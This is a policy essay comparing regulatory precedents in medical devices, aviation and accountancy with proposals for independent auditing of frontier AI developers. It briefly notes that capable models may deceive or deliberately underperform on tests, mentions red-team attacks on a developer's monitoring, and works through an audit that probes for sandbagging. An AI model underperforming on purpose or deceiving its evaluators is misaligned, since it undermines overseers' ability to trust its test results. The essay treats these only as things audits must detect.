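The programme has stayed small. The FDA receives thousands of 510(k)s a year, and about half qualify for the programme, according to the FDA's *510(k) Third Party Review Program*, but private reviewers sent in only 67 to 77 accepted files in each full year of the data. Two firms handled 226 of the 233 finished files. One likely reason for the programme's low use is that the FDA often repeated the reviewers' work, which it has promised to stop doing. During the pandemic, the FDA itself hired an outside organisation to review more than a hundred requests for emergency authorisation of Covid tests.

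The European Union gives private reviewers more power. National authorities designate "notified bodies", mostly private companies, to examine a manufacturer's technical files and factories. For all but the lowest-risk devices, the manufacturer needs a certificate from a notified body before it can sell, and usually no regulator makes a separate decision. The manufacturer chooses and pays the notified body. The body's staff must keep what they learn confidential, except from the authorities. The authorities can also restrict or withdraw the body's designation.

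This system failed badly in the case of Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French breast implant manufacturer whose notified body was the German testing company TÜV Rheinland. For years PIP filled most of its implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the medical gel in its approved design. French government inspectors uncovered the fraud in March 2010, after surgeons reported that the implants ruptured unusually often. Around 300,000 women worldwide had received PIP implants. A French court later sentenced the company's founder to four years in prison.

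TÜV Rheinland visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008, according to the EU Court of Justice's 2017 judgment in *Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland*. It announced every visit and never inspected PIP's business records or had the implants examined. Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient, argued that delivery notes and invoices would have exposed the switch. The court held that EU law had imposed no general duty to make unannounced visits, inspect records or examine devices, although a notified body had to act if it saw evidence that a device might break the rules. TÜV Rheinland maintained that PIP had deceived it too, but a Paris appeal court found it negligent in 2021.

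PIP knew the date of each visit, so it could hide the industrial silicone beforehand. Its paperwork looked fine because TÜV Rheinland saw only what PIP wanted it to see. An AI evaluator that tests only the model a company hands over would be in a similar position.

The EU's Medical Device Regulation, which applied from May 2021, required notified bodies to audit manufacturers at least once a year and to make an unannounced visit at least once every five years, testing samples from production. Experts from the European Commission and other member states joined national authorities in vetting the notified bodies. Fewer bodies qualified under the stricter vetting, manufacturers queued for certificates, and in 2023 the EU extended the deadlines for many older devices to 2027 or 2028.

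### Master files

A master file lets the FDA review a supplier's trade secret without the supplier disclosing it to the company seeking product approval. Suppose a catheter manufacturer buys a coating from a chemical firm. The FDA wants to know what is in the coating, but the chemical firm fears that the manufacturer would copy the recipe. The chemical firm can send the recipe directly to the FDA in a master file and give the manufacturer a letter of authorisation. The manufacturer includes the letter in its application, which allows the FDA's reviewer to open the master file.

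If the reviewer finds a problem with the coating, the FDA sends the details to the chemical firm and tells the catheter manufacturer only that a problem exists. The FDA reads a master file when an application refers to it, but does not approve the file in its own right. The chemical firm must tell its customers when it changes something that affects them, and it can withdraw a customer's permission to rely on the file. A company that builds a medical product on a frontier AI model could use a similar arrangement if the developer refused to show it how the model was trained.

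A master file keeps a supplier's manufacturing process secret, which leaves few people able to check it. In 2018 manufacturers in many countries recalled valsartan, a blood-pressure drug, after tests found a probable carcinogen called NDMA in the active ingredient from a Chinese supplier, Zhejiang Huahai. The impurity came from a change the supplier had made to its process years earlier. The FDA's leaders said afterwards that neither regulators nor industry had fully understood how the process could produce NDMA. Wider access to the master file might not have exposed the danger, but the drug companies selling the pills had little chance to look for it.

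### How the FAA delegates certification

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issues a type certificate to approve an aircraft design and an airworthiness certificate, at the end of production, to confirm that an individual plane is safe to operate. It has long appointed private individuals, called designees, to do parts of this work. For example, a designated engineering representative who specialises in aircraft structures can examine a manufacturer's test data and approve it on the FAA's behalf. Some designees are consultants the manufacturer hires, and others are its employees. The FAA checks designees' experience, supervises them and may dismiss them at any time for any reason it considers appropriate.

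In 2005 the FAA created Organization Designation Authorization (ODA), under which it delegates authority to a whole organisation. Boeing's ODA unit consists of Boeing employees who act for the FAA while Boeing pays their salaries. The FAA (2026) describes the unit as an independent group within the company.

This is convenient for an industry full of trade secrets, because confidential material never has to leave the building. Members of the unit can see drawings, test results and production lines, and can question the engineer who did the work in person. But when they delay a plane, they are delaying their own employer's product.

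### The Boeing 737 MAX

The 737 MAX had software called MCAS, which pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated the plane was pitched up too steeply. It relied on one sensor at a time. Faulty readings set it off on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, and the two crashes killed 346 people.

In the original design, MCAS could act only in unusual high-speed manoeuvres and move the horizontal tail by at most 0.6 degrees at a time. Boeing later extended it to low speeds and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. The FAA had delegated much of the safety assessment to Boeing's unit, and key FAA staff did not know how powerful the system had become. An international panel of aviation authorities concluded in October 2019 that the FAA had been too little involved, and had known too little about MCAS, to assess Boeing's work independently.

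In a 2021 settlement with the Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS, though a jury acquitted the only one prosecutors charged. A separate failure was the pressure on the unit itself. In a 2016 Boeing survey obtained by congressional investigators, 39% of the unit members who responded had perceived undue pressure, and 29% worried about what would happen if they reported it.

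Congress kept delegation but changed its terms in the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020. The FAA must now approve each member of a manufacturer's unit and assign its own advisers to communicate with them. Interfering with a unit member's work now carries civil penalties. Manufacturers must give the FAA safety-critical information about their designs, and the FAA must review the assumptions behind a novel critical feature before it delegates the approval.

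The Act also required an expert review of Boeing. The panel included people from NASA, labour unions, airlines and other manufacturers, according to the FAA's *Organization Designation Authorization (ODA) Office*. Its report, published in February 2024, found that Boeing had reorganised the unit in a way that reduced opportunities for retaliation. But managers could still punish a unit member through decisions about pay and whom to lay off first.

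The FAA has sanctioned Boeing mainly by reducing its authority and renewing it for shorter periods. It stopped Boeing from issuing airworthiness certificates for the MAX in 2019 and, because of production faults, for the 787 in 2022. In May 2022 it renewed the ODA for three years instead of the standard five to push Boeing to improve, according to a letter from the Senate Commerce Committee (2025). In January 2024 a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines MAX in mid-air because Boeing workers had not refitted its bolts. The FAA renewed the ODA for another three years from June 2025, according to AVweb's *FAA Extends Boeing’s Delegated Inspection Program Amid Safety Improvements*.

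The FAA restored Boeing's power to issue airworthiness certificates in stages. From 29 September 2025, the FAA and Boeing issued them in alternate weeks for some MAX and 787 planes (FAA, 2025). After eight months, the FAA reported that its findings on production quality were comparable whether it or Boeing had issued the certificates, and it returned the job entirely to Boeing on 20 July 2026. Alternating weeks was a sensible way to compare an insider with an outsider, and AI companies could copy it. But Boeing knew about the comparison and had good reason to be careful, like a hospital during a survey week. The trial also covered finished planes, whereas the MCAS failure was in the approval of a design.

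The latest test of design approval was the MAX 10, the largest version of the plane. The FAA cleared it on 20 October 2026 after extensive safety reviews and thousands of hours of test flights, according to OPB's *FAA clears the way for airlines to put Boeing's long-delayed 737 Max* (2026). EconoTimes' *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX-10, Triggering Safety Upgrade Deadlines* (2026) reported that the approval also triggered a deadline for safety upgrades to MAX planes registered in the United States.

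### Protected safety reporting

Inspectors miss a great deal that pilots, mechanics and air traffic controllers notice. In December 1974, a TWA airliner hit a mountain in Virginia after its crew misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control and descended too early. A United Airlines crew had nearly made the same mistake six weeks earlier. United warned its own pilots, but there was no national system for warning pilots at other airlines.

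The FAA set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System in response. Pilots distrusted a scheme for reporting their own mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so NASA, which cannot punish them, has collected the reports since 1976 with FAA funding. NASA's analysts read each report and may call the writer for details, then remove names and other identifying facts before adding it to a public database.

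A pilot who reports a violation within ten days can avoid a fine or suspension, even if the FAA learns of it another way. The violation must have been inadvertent, and the pilot must have had no other violation in the previous five years. The protection does not cover crimes or accidents. Many airlines also run a separate programme in which a committee from the airline, the union and the FAA reviews employees' reports and agrees on what to fix.

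These schemes might not have exposed MCAS, because they mainly serve people who operate aircraft, and the people who knew most about MCAS were aircraft designers. A whistleblower law already protected airline workers from retaliation, and the 2020 Act extended it to manufacturers' employees.

Reports also help only if someone acts on them. In January 2025 an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing 67 people. Investigators reviewed voluntary reports and FAA data from 2011 to 2024 and found that helicopters near the airport had set off an airliner's collision-avoidance alarm at least once a month.

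### Comparison with finance

Private reviewers in all these fields hold authority that a public body can revoke. AI evaluators have no such authority. In most of these fields, as in finance, the company under review pays for the review. The fields differ most in who makes the final decision. A financial auditor and a European notified body sign their own conclusions, while in the American hospital and device programmes the private reviewer makes a recommendation and a government agency decides.

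| Arrangement | Who grants authority | What the reviewer sees | How secrets stay secret | Who pays | How authority ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US financial audit | State boards license individuals; the PCAOB registers firms | Accounts, contracts, staff | Professional duty of confidentiality | The audited company | Loss of licence or registration |
| US hospital accreditation | CMS | Wards, staff, patient records | Privacy contract; most reports unpublished | The hospital | CMS withdraws approval |
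| FDA third-party review | FDA | The manufacturer's full 510(k) file | Legal ban on disclosing trade secrets | The manufacturer | Expiry after three years, or earlier suspension or withdrawal |
| EU notified bodies | National authorities | Technical files, factories, product samples | Duty of professional secrecy | The manufacturer | National authority restricts or withdraws designation |
| Master files | No delegation; the FDA reviews | The supplier's recipe or process | The FDA withholds it from the customer | The FDA, partly from industry fees | Supplier withdraws the customer's permission |
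| FAA designees and ODA units | FAA | Designs, tests, production lines | Many reviewers are company employees | The manufacturer | FAA can end it at any time |
| Aviation Safety Reporting System | FAA, with NASA as the neutral collector | Voluntary reports | NASA removes identifying details | FAA | No protection for crimes, accidents or deliberate violations |

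## The case for private auditors, as a new profession or within accountancy

A developer cannot settle every doubt about its AI systems by publishing more, because some of the details would help attackers or competitors. Brundage and colleagues, who make the fullest case for private auditors, expect public information to become less revealing over time. Developers may keep their most dangerous systems for internal use, where people who test public products cannot examine them, and may publish less about how criminals could misuse a model. More capable models may give deceptive answers or deliberately underperform on tests.

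Someone therefore has to examine the confidential material, and Brundage and colleagues don't want companies to assess themselves. A company's safety staff know its systems best, but competition with other companies can put them under pressure to narrow their tests or approve a release early. Members of a close-knit team may also keep their doubts to themselves. An auditor who works with several developers can recognise a problem at one company that another has already solved.

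The same paper gives two reasons not to leave the job to governments. Most would struggle to hire and keep enough specialists, or to adapt as fast as the technology changes. Governments will also write and enforce the rules for AI, so making them the main auditors would concentrate a lot of power. Governments would still set minimum standards for auditors, supervise them and punish negligence. However, some of the paper's best evidence that outside testing works comes from governments. Britain's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart found safety problems before release, which the developers then fixed. Governments can evidently hire some capable testers, though perhaps not enough to examine whole companies all year round.

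Audits could also help companies sell AI. A hospital can't test a frontier model properly, but it could rely on an audit that many customers share. Insurers, some of which refuse to cover harm from AI, would have better data for setting premiums. Careful developers would benefit because, at the moment, a careless competitor can make the same safety claims for less money. However, if only careful developers volunteer, they will pay for audits while the public remains exposed to harm from the others.

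### What the auditors would examine

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to verify a company's claims about each of four groups of risks (misuse, unintended behaviour, theft or tampering, and social effects), then judge its practices against its own policies, the law and industry best practice. They compared the four groups with the 300 latest entries in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harm involving AI. The groups covered every incident except those that did little harm or involved other kinds of AI, such as self-driving cars. This is a fairly easy test to pass, because past incidents can't show whether the groups cover disasters that have not happened yet.

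Auditors would have fewer rules to audit against for social effects, such as emotional dependence on chatbots. California's and New York's frontier AI laws, SB 53 and the RAISE Act, don't cover these effects, and company policies cover them only partly.

Brundage and colleagues insist that auditors look at the whole company. An auditor can be right about one model and wrong about the danger the company poses, which they call an abstraction error. They describe four ways to make one:

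- The auditor examines the well-behaved public product and misses a riskier internal model with wider permissions.
- The company changes something after the audit, for instance by loosening a filter or letting the model use a new tool.
- Each part is safe alone, but the assembled system is not. A model that refuses a harmful request in a chat may carry it out in small steps when it works as an agent.
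- The company protects its public service well but stores its model weights carelessly. A thief who copies the weights can run the model without any of the safeguards.

The FAA made the second mistake with the 737 MAX, when key staff did not know that Boeing had made MCAS much more powerful than in the original design.

To avoid these errors, auditors would study the company's models and software, its computing hardware, and how it makes decisions, including who approves a release and what incentives the people writing the safety documents face. The auditors' conclusions would also expire, so they would review slow-changing matters such as safety culture once or twice a year, return after a major release or incident, and use automated monitoring for settings that can change overnight.

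### Four levels of assurance

No audit can check everything, so Brundage and colleagues want each one to have an AI Assurance Level that shows readers how much the auditor took on trust.

| Level | Duration | What the auditor examines | What the auditor assumes | What the auditor might conclude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 (limited) | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system, selected documents, a few key staff | The company's statements are true | We found no sign of this danger in the time and with the access we had |
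| AAL-2 (moderate) | Months or more | One or more systems in greater depth, samples of logs, records of decisions and computing use, staff from several departments | The samples are representative and the company is not actively deceiving us | The company's tests gave the same results when we repeated them, and it followed its release rules |
| AAL-3 (high) | Several years | All models, training data and relevant decisions, with continuous monitoring | The monitoring works, and at least one auditor is honest and competent | The company has carried out no secret training run above an agreed size |
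| AAL-4 (very high) | Continuous | All of this plus the hardware itself, tamper-evident logs and surprise inspections by several independent teams | Nobody has invented a wholly new way to cheat | The company has kept its commitments, even if it tried hard to evade us |

Audits at the first two levels can catch mistakes and sloppiness, but only those at the upper two can catch determined deception. In January the paper described AAL-3 as very difficult at best and AAL-4 as infeasible. It gave early and late 2027 as guesses for when they might become possible, if people began investing soon. An AAL-2 auditor could not detect a training run that the company had kept secret, so verifying a promise to slow AI development would need at least AAL-3. For an agreement between the United States and China, the paper suggests AAL-4.

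The paper recommends AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. It counts METR's review of an Anthropic report on sabotage among the first AAL-1 audits. It projected that AAL-2 would become achievable by the middle of 2026. METR's assessment of Anthropic that autumn came fairly close to AAL-2 in some respects, but partway through, Anthropic dropped the topic of how it divides its computing power. An AAL-2 auditor would normally see records of this.

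Cost is probably not the main obstacle. The paper's very rough estimates are $300,000 to $600,000 for an AAL-1 audit, $1 million or more for AAL-2, and several million dollars a year for the upper levels. By comparison, Enron paid Arthur Andersen $25 million for its audit in 2000.

### One claim at AAL-1 and AAL-2

A developer might claim that its new model, with safeguards on, cannot give a beginner useful help in breaking into a company's network. The developer might also claim that it ran every test its safety policy requires before releasing the model.

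An AAL-1 audit might last three weeks. The auditors can send requests to several versions of the model, read its reasoning and switch off the filters that block dangerous questions and answers. They give it 50 hacking tasks of their own. The model solves four with the filters off and none with them on, and the auditors spend a few days trying to trick the filters without success. To check the second part, they read the policy and the test results the developer gives them, and ask the head of safety who approved the release. Everything matches. They report that in three weeks they found no evidence that the model could give a beginner useful help, and that they relied on the developer's documents for the history of its tests.

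An AAL-2 auditor has several months and repeats some of the developer's work. Her team chooses five of the developer's 20 internal tests, runs them again and reads the original logs. They find that the developer ran one hacking test twice, allowing the model ten attempts at each task and then 100, and reported only the lower score, from the first run. The team removes all safeguards, gives the model better tools and examines its internal workings for signs that it is deliberately underperforming. This time it solves 19 of the 50 tasks. They also compare its answers statistically with those of the public product, to check that the developer has given them the model that customers use.

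The release checklist has a tick beside every test. But an engineer on the product team remembers that one test finished two days after launch, and the logs confirm it.

The AAL-2 auditor would reject the second part of the claim. The first part might still be true, but it depends much more on the filters than the AAL-1 audit suggested, so she would want to test them harder. The AAL-1 report was accurate about its team's findings, but a reader who skipped the sentence saying it relied on documents would have been badly misled. Neither auditor would be likely to discover an unfiltered copy of the model that the developer kept for its own engineers and never mentioned.

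### Who would admit and supervise them

Brundage and colleagues want organisations already working on AI evaluation to set up an accreditation programme with tiers of certification and speciality endorsements. A single evaluator who makes ordinary conflict-of-interest disclosures could perform an AAL-1 audit. Audits at AAL-2 and above would require accredited organisations, stricter independence rules, and one lead auditor responsible for any specialists it brought in.

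Policymakers would also create a nonprofit "auditor of auditors" modelled on the PCAOB. It could move as fast as the private sector and revoke an auditor's accreditation, and the government would have the final say over its standards.

The PCAOB offers mixed support for this plan. Its inspectors can examine an auditor's files, but the SEC's recent overhaul of the board shows how much a supervisor depends on the government in power. An AI supervisor could also be overhauled after an election. Of the paper's descriptions of the four levels, only the one for AAL-3 mentions an oversight body with the power to inspect audits. Inspections would be at least as useful at the lower levels, where auditors take more on trust and where all the work will be for now.

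Many of the paper's authors work for organisations that would gain business or influence from such a system. They include staff of METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and UL Solutions, a company that tests and certifies products. Two more work for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up that insures companies against damage by AI agents. These interests are a reason to involve other people in deciding who qualifies. They don't make the argument wrong, and people who do the work are the most likely to understand it.

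### The view that the profession already exists

Some people in the audit business think much of this design is unnecessary. In *We Already Have a Framework for AI Assurance*, Shea Brown (2026) argues that assurance professionals settled decades ago how an independent examiner should work and report, and that AI needs new criteria within that framework. Brown's firm, BABL AI, sells AI audits and an auditor certificate.

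The framework he has in mind is ISAE 3000, the international standard for assurance on anything other than past financial information. The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board publishes it, and the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) has very similar rules.

ISAE 3000 separates five roles. One party is responsible for what is being examined, and another measures it. A third commissions the work, an independent practitioner signs the conclusion, and the intended users rely on it. One organisation can fill several of these roles. In an AI audit, the developer might be responsible for the model, a specialist evaluator might measure what it can do, and a regulator might commission and use the report.

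The practitioner must judge the subject against suitable criteria, meaning ones that are relevant, complete, reliable, neutral and understandable. Brown points out that nobody can audit the claim that a system is fair. But an auditor can check whether a hiring system selects people from different groups at rates within a stated tolerance. The hacking claim in the example above is also too vague to audit as it stands. Before signing, an auditor would have to define what a beginner knows, which tasks count as useful help and how many attempts the model gets.

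ISAE 3000 also has two levels of assurance. For limited assurance, the practitioner reports whether anything came to light to suggest a material misstatement. Reasonable assurance takes more work and results in a positive opinion. The sample conclusions for AAL-1 and AAL-2 follow much the same pattern, and Brundage and colleagues cite this distinction. For AAL-4, they draw on the verification of arms control treaties instead. At the levels achievable today, then, the new profession would work largely with ideas that accountants already use.

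ISAE 3000 already distinguishes between checking a company's claim and measuring something afresh. In an attestation engagement, the practitioner checks a measurement someone else has made, much as METR did when it reviewed Anthropic's Risk Report. In a direct engagement, the practitioner does the measuring, as METR did when it estimated how much Anthropic's progress had accelerated.

Brown can test his argument against the independent audits that the EU's Digital Services Act requires of very large online platforms. These audits cover the algorithms that recommend and moderate content. The European Commission based its audit method on ISAE 3000 and required reasonable assurance. BABL AI had lobbied for this, so Brown is judging a policy he supported. In his account, the large accounting firms handled procedural questions well, such as whether a platform had a process for managing risk. They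 struggled to assess how the algorithms behaved, because hardly any criteria existed and each firm had to devise its own from the text of the law.

Brown blames the lack of criteria, not the framework. That seems fair, but without criteria two firms could follow ISAE 3000 perfectly and reach different conclusions about the same algorithm. A new profession would face the same difficulty. Brundage and colleagues accept that audits need meaningful standards to measure companies against. Cotra's objection, that developers don't yet make claims an auditor could find true or false, applies whether the auditors are accountants or members of a new profession.

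### What accountants say they can offer

The AICPA wants its members to evaluate AI systems. Journal of Accountancy's *A new frontier*, by a writer on the institute's staff, presents certified public accountants as well suited to the work because they are licensed, follow rules on independence and practise professional scepticism. The article predicts that AI audits will resemble SOC 2 reports, in which an accountant examines how a service company keeps its systems secure and available and its customers' data private. CPA Canada's *Accountants play a critical role in building trust in AI* (2025) announced a joint paper with the AICPA that made a similar case. PwC UK already offers formal assurance on the controls surrounding a company's AI systems.

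The Accounting Today opinion piece *The profession that could fix AI governance hasn't been asked* argues that AI can be audited despite how fast it changes. A bank's auditor examines the controls that govern its millions of transactions rather than checking each one, and an AI auditor would likewise examine the training objectives and tests that shape a model's answers. Developers keep most of this material secret, along with the model weights, so the piece concludes that an auditor today would have to disclaim an opinion.

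The comparison with a bank is limited because nobody can reliably predict a model's behaviour from its training objectives, whereas someone who understands a bank's controls can usually predict what will happen to a payment. An AI auditor therefore has to test the behaviour as well. The conclusion about disclaimers is also too broad, because the evidence an auditor needs depends on the claim she is checking. For example, she can find out from logs whether a company ran its tests before release, without seeing the weights.

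The sequel, Accounting Today's *Building the architecture before the crash*, defines materiality without reference to money. A weakness is material if a reasonable professional who knew about it would not have relied on the system for the task. This helps a law firm decide whether to let a model draft contracts. It is less useful for assessing the risk of a catastrophe, which would also harm people who never chose to rely on the model. It also doesn't tell an auditor how to add up several small weaknesses, whereas the pump maker's auditor could add up errors in dollars.

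The same piece proposes an adverse finding for any system whose developer set its own materiality threshold without outside review. But a developer could set its own threshold and still make true claims, so accountants would have to redefine the adverse opinion before applying it to AI.

### The AICPA and AIUC certification

In October 2026 the AICPA and AIUC, a start-up, announced a joint certification. It combines a SOC 2 report with AIUC-1, AIUC's own standard for AI agents (The Professions Cloud, *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)*, 2026). The partners call it the first comprehensive independent review of business risk from AI systems and agents (Bramwell, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*, 2026). The scheme is still a pilot, and the Journal of Accountancy reports that a full launch is expected in early 2027.

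SOC 2 covers the company's general controls. AIUC-1 adds technical tests of the agent itself, according to Sensiba, an accounting firm that sells AIUC-1 audits. Combining the two puts new AI content inside an established kind of report, which is close to what Brown recommends. KPMG put one of its own agents through independent adversarial testing to obtain an AIUC-1 certificate.

AIUC wrote the standard, accredits the auditors who apply it, and also sells insurance, as Goldman (2025) reported in *Who covers the damage when an AI agent goes rogue?* when the company launched with $15 million from investors including Anthropic co-founder Ben Mann. An insurer that pays for accidents has a good reason to want strict tests, but a young company looking for customers has a reason to make the certificate easy to get. Outsiders can't yet tell which incentive will matter more.

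KPMG's position could become awkward too. It is a certified customer, it has joined the group of companies that helps shape the standard, and an AIUC co-founder spoke of a "broader assurance relationship" between them. If KPMG starts selling AIUC-1 audits, it will be auditing other companies against a standard it helps shape and has an interest in promoting.

The certification also has a narrower purpose than the audits Brundage and colleagues propose. It is meant for businesses that build or buy AI agents, and a certificate for a customer-service agent is little evidence of whether the underlying frontier model could help someone make a weapon. Brundage and colleagues argue that an audit of a company building on a frontier model is fully credible only if someone has audited that model as well. Two of Brundage's co-authors come from AIUC, so at least some people see the two schemes as complementary.

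### What each side lacks

The accountants' biggest weakness is technical. Brown says that the people best placed to test AI systems often have little training in assurance, and that people trained in assurance often have little technical training. The EU audits support his point about accountants, as does METR's attack on Anthropic's monitoring systems, which uncovered vulnerabilities that no review of policies and procedures would have found.

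AI also creates a sampling problem that accountants rarely meet. A model may answer the same question differently on each attempt, whereas an invoice stays the same. If a model does something dangerous once in 1,000 attempts, an auditor who tries 200 times has an 82% chance of seeing nothing wrong. She would need about 3,000 attempts to bring that down to 5%. In a product with millions of users, a failure rate of one in 1,000 would mean many failures. Brown acknowledges that ISAE 3000 gives no settled guidance on how large such a sample should be.

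The claim that accountants are already adequately supervised is weaker than it looks, because PCAOB inspectors check audits of listed companies and brokers, not SOC 2 reports. Accounting firms review one another's SOC 2 work under a programme run by their own institute, an arrangement Congress stopped relying on for listed companies' auditors after Enron. The Journal of Accountancy reports warnings from accountants that a push for "fast and easy" SOC reports could damage quality and objectivity.

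Accountants may also let the client decide too much. In Journal of Accountancy, Danielle Supkis Cheek of the software company Caseware describes a "scope negotiation" in which the vendor first considers the risks it wants to guard against, which later helps determine the criteria. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be able to set their own criteria, which is the better approach. Andersen let Enron's errors pass by measuring them against a more flattering version of its earnings, and an AI company that helps choose the test could benefit similarly.

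The common complaint that accountancy moves too slowly is less convincing. CPA Practice Advisor's *AICPA Seeks Public Comment on Proposed Updates to Attestation Standards* reports that the institute's revised rules would apply only to work that begins on or after 15 June 2029, although firms could adopt them earlier. That would be far too slow for a list of dangerous capabilities, but these are general rules about evidence and reporting, which do not need to change with every new model. The technical criteria do, and a separate body can update those more often, as AIUC does every quarter.

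AI evaluators have the opposite weakness. Brundage and colleagues surveyed the field at the end of 2025 and found that published reports often left out the methods and sometimes the evaluator's name. Companies and evaluators usually didn't explain in detail which threats they had in mind. METR publishes its terms of access, which is a good start. But the PCAOB can demand to see a financial auditor's working papers, and no inspector has that power over METR.

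Accounting expertise and AI expertise overlap more than this debate suggests. For example, an accountant with no knowledge of AI could have raised METR's objections to the sample size and questions in Anthropic's survey.

Almost everyone recommends a mixed team. Richard Jackson of Ernst & Young, quoted in the Journal of Accountancy, recommends pairing an auditor with a technical specialist. Brundage and colleagues suggest groups of organisations with different skills. There is precedent for this in financial auditing, where auditors already bring in actuaries to check a company's pension liabilities.

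But one person or firm still has to sign the conclusion, and the two camps disagree about who it should be. Only a licensed accounting firm can issue a SOC 2 report, so the accountant leads in the AICPA scheme. Under the proposal for a new profession, any suitably accredited organisation could lead. A leader who cannot follow the specialist's work is signing something they cannot judge, which is a serious risk when a model's test results depend on how skilfully someone ran the tests. In the example of the hacking claim, an experienced evaluator should lead the work on what the model can do. An accountant could lead the check on whether the developer ran its tests before the launch, and might do it better than the evaluator.

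## The case for requiring audits and registering auditors by law

An AI company can refuse an audit, and careless companies have more reason to refuse than careful ones. Supporters of legislation conclude that an auditing profession will not form by itself. Firms won't train auditors unless they expect clients every year, and strict auditors will lose business to lenient ones unless someone keeps the lenient ones out. Lawmakers would therefore have to require audits and control who may carry them out.

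Experience in other industries partly supports this. Private reviewers have plenty of work where the law requires or rewards their reviews, as it does for Europe's notified bodies and American hospital accreditors. The FDA's private reviewers offer manufacturers little that the FDA doesn't, and they receive few submissions.

An auditing profession can develop before the law requires audits, as accountancy did. New York created the title of certified public accountant in 1896, and most companies on the New York Stock Exchange already paid for audits before Congress began to require them in 1933. Investors and lenders wanted audits because they had money at stake. But most of the people an AI catastrophe would hurt are not investors in the company responsible, so they can't withhold their money until someone checks its safety claims. AI companies therefore face less pressure to accept audits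 than companies that needed investors' money did.

California's SB 53, passed in 2025, requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, but it does not require an outside audit. The campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation argued in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) that without a strong requirement for outside verification, the state might enforce the law only in fairly egregious cases. This seems likely, because a regulator who sees only what a company publishes will mostly learn of violations that the company admits or that hurt someone. Ziosi and colleagues view SB 53 more favourably in *Trust but Verify* (2026), as a way to gather evidence for later laws, but they also want California to strengthen its system for evaluating AI.

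### Fathom's proposal

The nonprofit Fathom wants governments to designate private bodies, called independent verification organisations (IVOs), as competent to assess AI systems. California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) names Fathom as the source of SB 813, a California bill by Senator Jerry McNerney. The bill's 2025 version, which used a different name for IVOs, shows how such a scheme could create its own demand.

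A private body would have applied to California's attorney general with a plan for keeping certain risks acceptably low, including cyberattacks, biological weapons and models that act beyond human control. The attorney general could approve the body for three years but could not modify its plan, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813*. The body would then certify developers' models and withdraw certificates from those that no longer met its requirements. As a reward for certification, if a model injured someone, a court would presume the developer had taken reasonable care unless the injured person proved otherwise, according to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026).

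The argument for this arrangement is that governments should decide how much risk is acceptable and leave private specialists to work out how to measure it. Several bodies could try different methods and update them faster than a legislature could amend a law. Participation would be voluntary, but protection in court would give most developers a reason to take part, as Medicare payments give hospitals a reason to seek accreditation.

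Fathom's approach has two problems. Verifiers can compete for developers' business by being lenient, so the scheme depends on a state official who notices and is willing to revoke their status. And a developer that thinks it is unlikely to face a lawsuit, perhaps because its riskiest models are only used internally, gains little from a certificate. The scheme would probably attract companies with many customers, but a legal duty would reach more of the companies that have something to hide.

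### What Illinois requires

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (Public Act 104-0538) requires a "large frontier developer" to hire an outsider every year to audit its compliance with the Act's main safety requirements. The duty begins on 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large frontier developer if that is later. To qualify, a company must train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and, together with its affiliates, have had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year, so a laboratory with billions from investors but few sales would be exempt.

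From the same date, the developer must publish and follow a frontier AI framework. The framework must cover ten topics, including how the developer tests for dangerous abilities, protects unreleased model weights, uses outside assessors and manages the risks of models that only its own staff use.

The Act defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The harm must come from expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, from serious crimes or cyberattacks that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight, or from a model's escape from human control. The definition does not cover emotional dependence on chatbots.

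The auditor must have "demonstrated competence", including experience employing or contracting with people who have technical expertise in frontier model safety, so an accounting firm could qualify by working with specialists. The auditor must also follow generally accepted auditing standards and best practices, though people dispute whether such standards exist for AI safety. The developer chooses the auditor without needing a state official's approval. The attorney general could presumably argue in court that an audit by an incompetent firm did not count, but only after the audit, if at all.

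Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, except the audit fee, which may not depend on the result. Banning payment by results addresses the crudest form of influence, but a developer can still hire a different firm next year if it dislikes this year's report, and the Act does not stop an auditor from taking a job with the developer as soon as the audit ends.

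Auditors can see all materials "reasonably necessary" for the work, including unredacted versions of everything the developer publishes under the Act. The developer may make them read documents on its premises, forbid them to copy or remove anything, restrict their notes and bind them to confidentiality. These precautions are understandable for material that could help someone steal a model. But an auditor who leaves with almost no notes lacks the file that a financial auditor must keep, and may be unable to defend a disputed finding. The Illinois General Assembly could have required the developer to store the auditor's file securely on site, but did not. The Act also provides access to materials without an express right to interview staff or test the models.

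The auditor's report must include:

- whether the developer substantially complied, and any material deviations, with the reasons for them and recommendations;
- a detailed assessment of its internal controls, including whether senior staff have the authority to make them work;
- the audit's methods and the kind of information the auditors reviewed;
- the people who took part, any conflicts of interest they had and how the firm managed them;
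- the lead auditor's signature.

The developer has 30 days after receiving the report to publish a summary and a redacted copy. It may redact whatever it must to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must explain the redactions as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full report for as long as a frontier model is in use, plus five years. The attorney general and the state's emergency management agency also receive the redacted copy, so even the officials who enforce the Act may not see the evidence behind a conclusion.

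The duty would improve on METR's arrangement with Anthropic by preventing a developer from dropping a topic midway if the law required the auditor to cover it. But the Act does not cover how a company divides its computing power between safety and capability, so Anthropic could still exclude that subject from the audit unless its own framework made promises about it. An Illinois auditor would also check whether the company had made materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. That could include a public risk report that is more reassuring than the confidential version, although the Act exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith.

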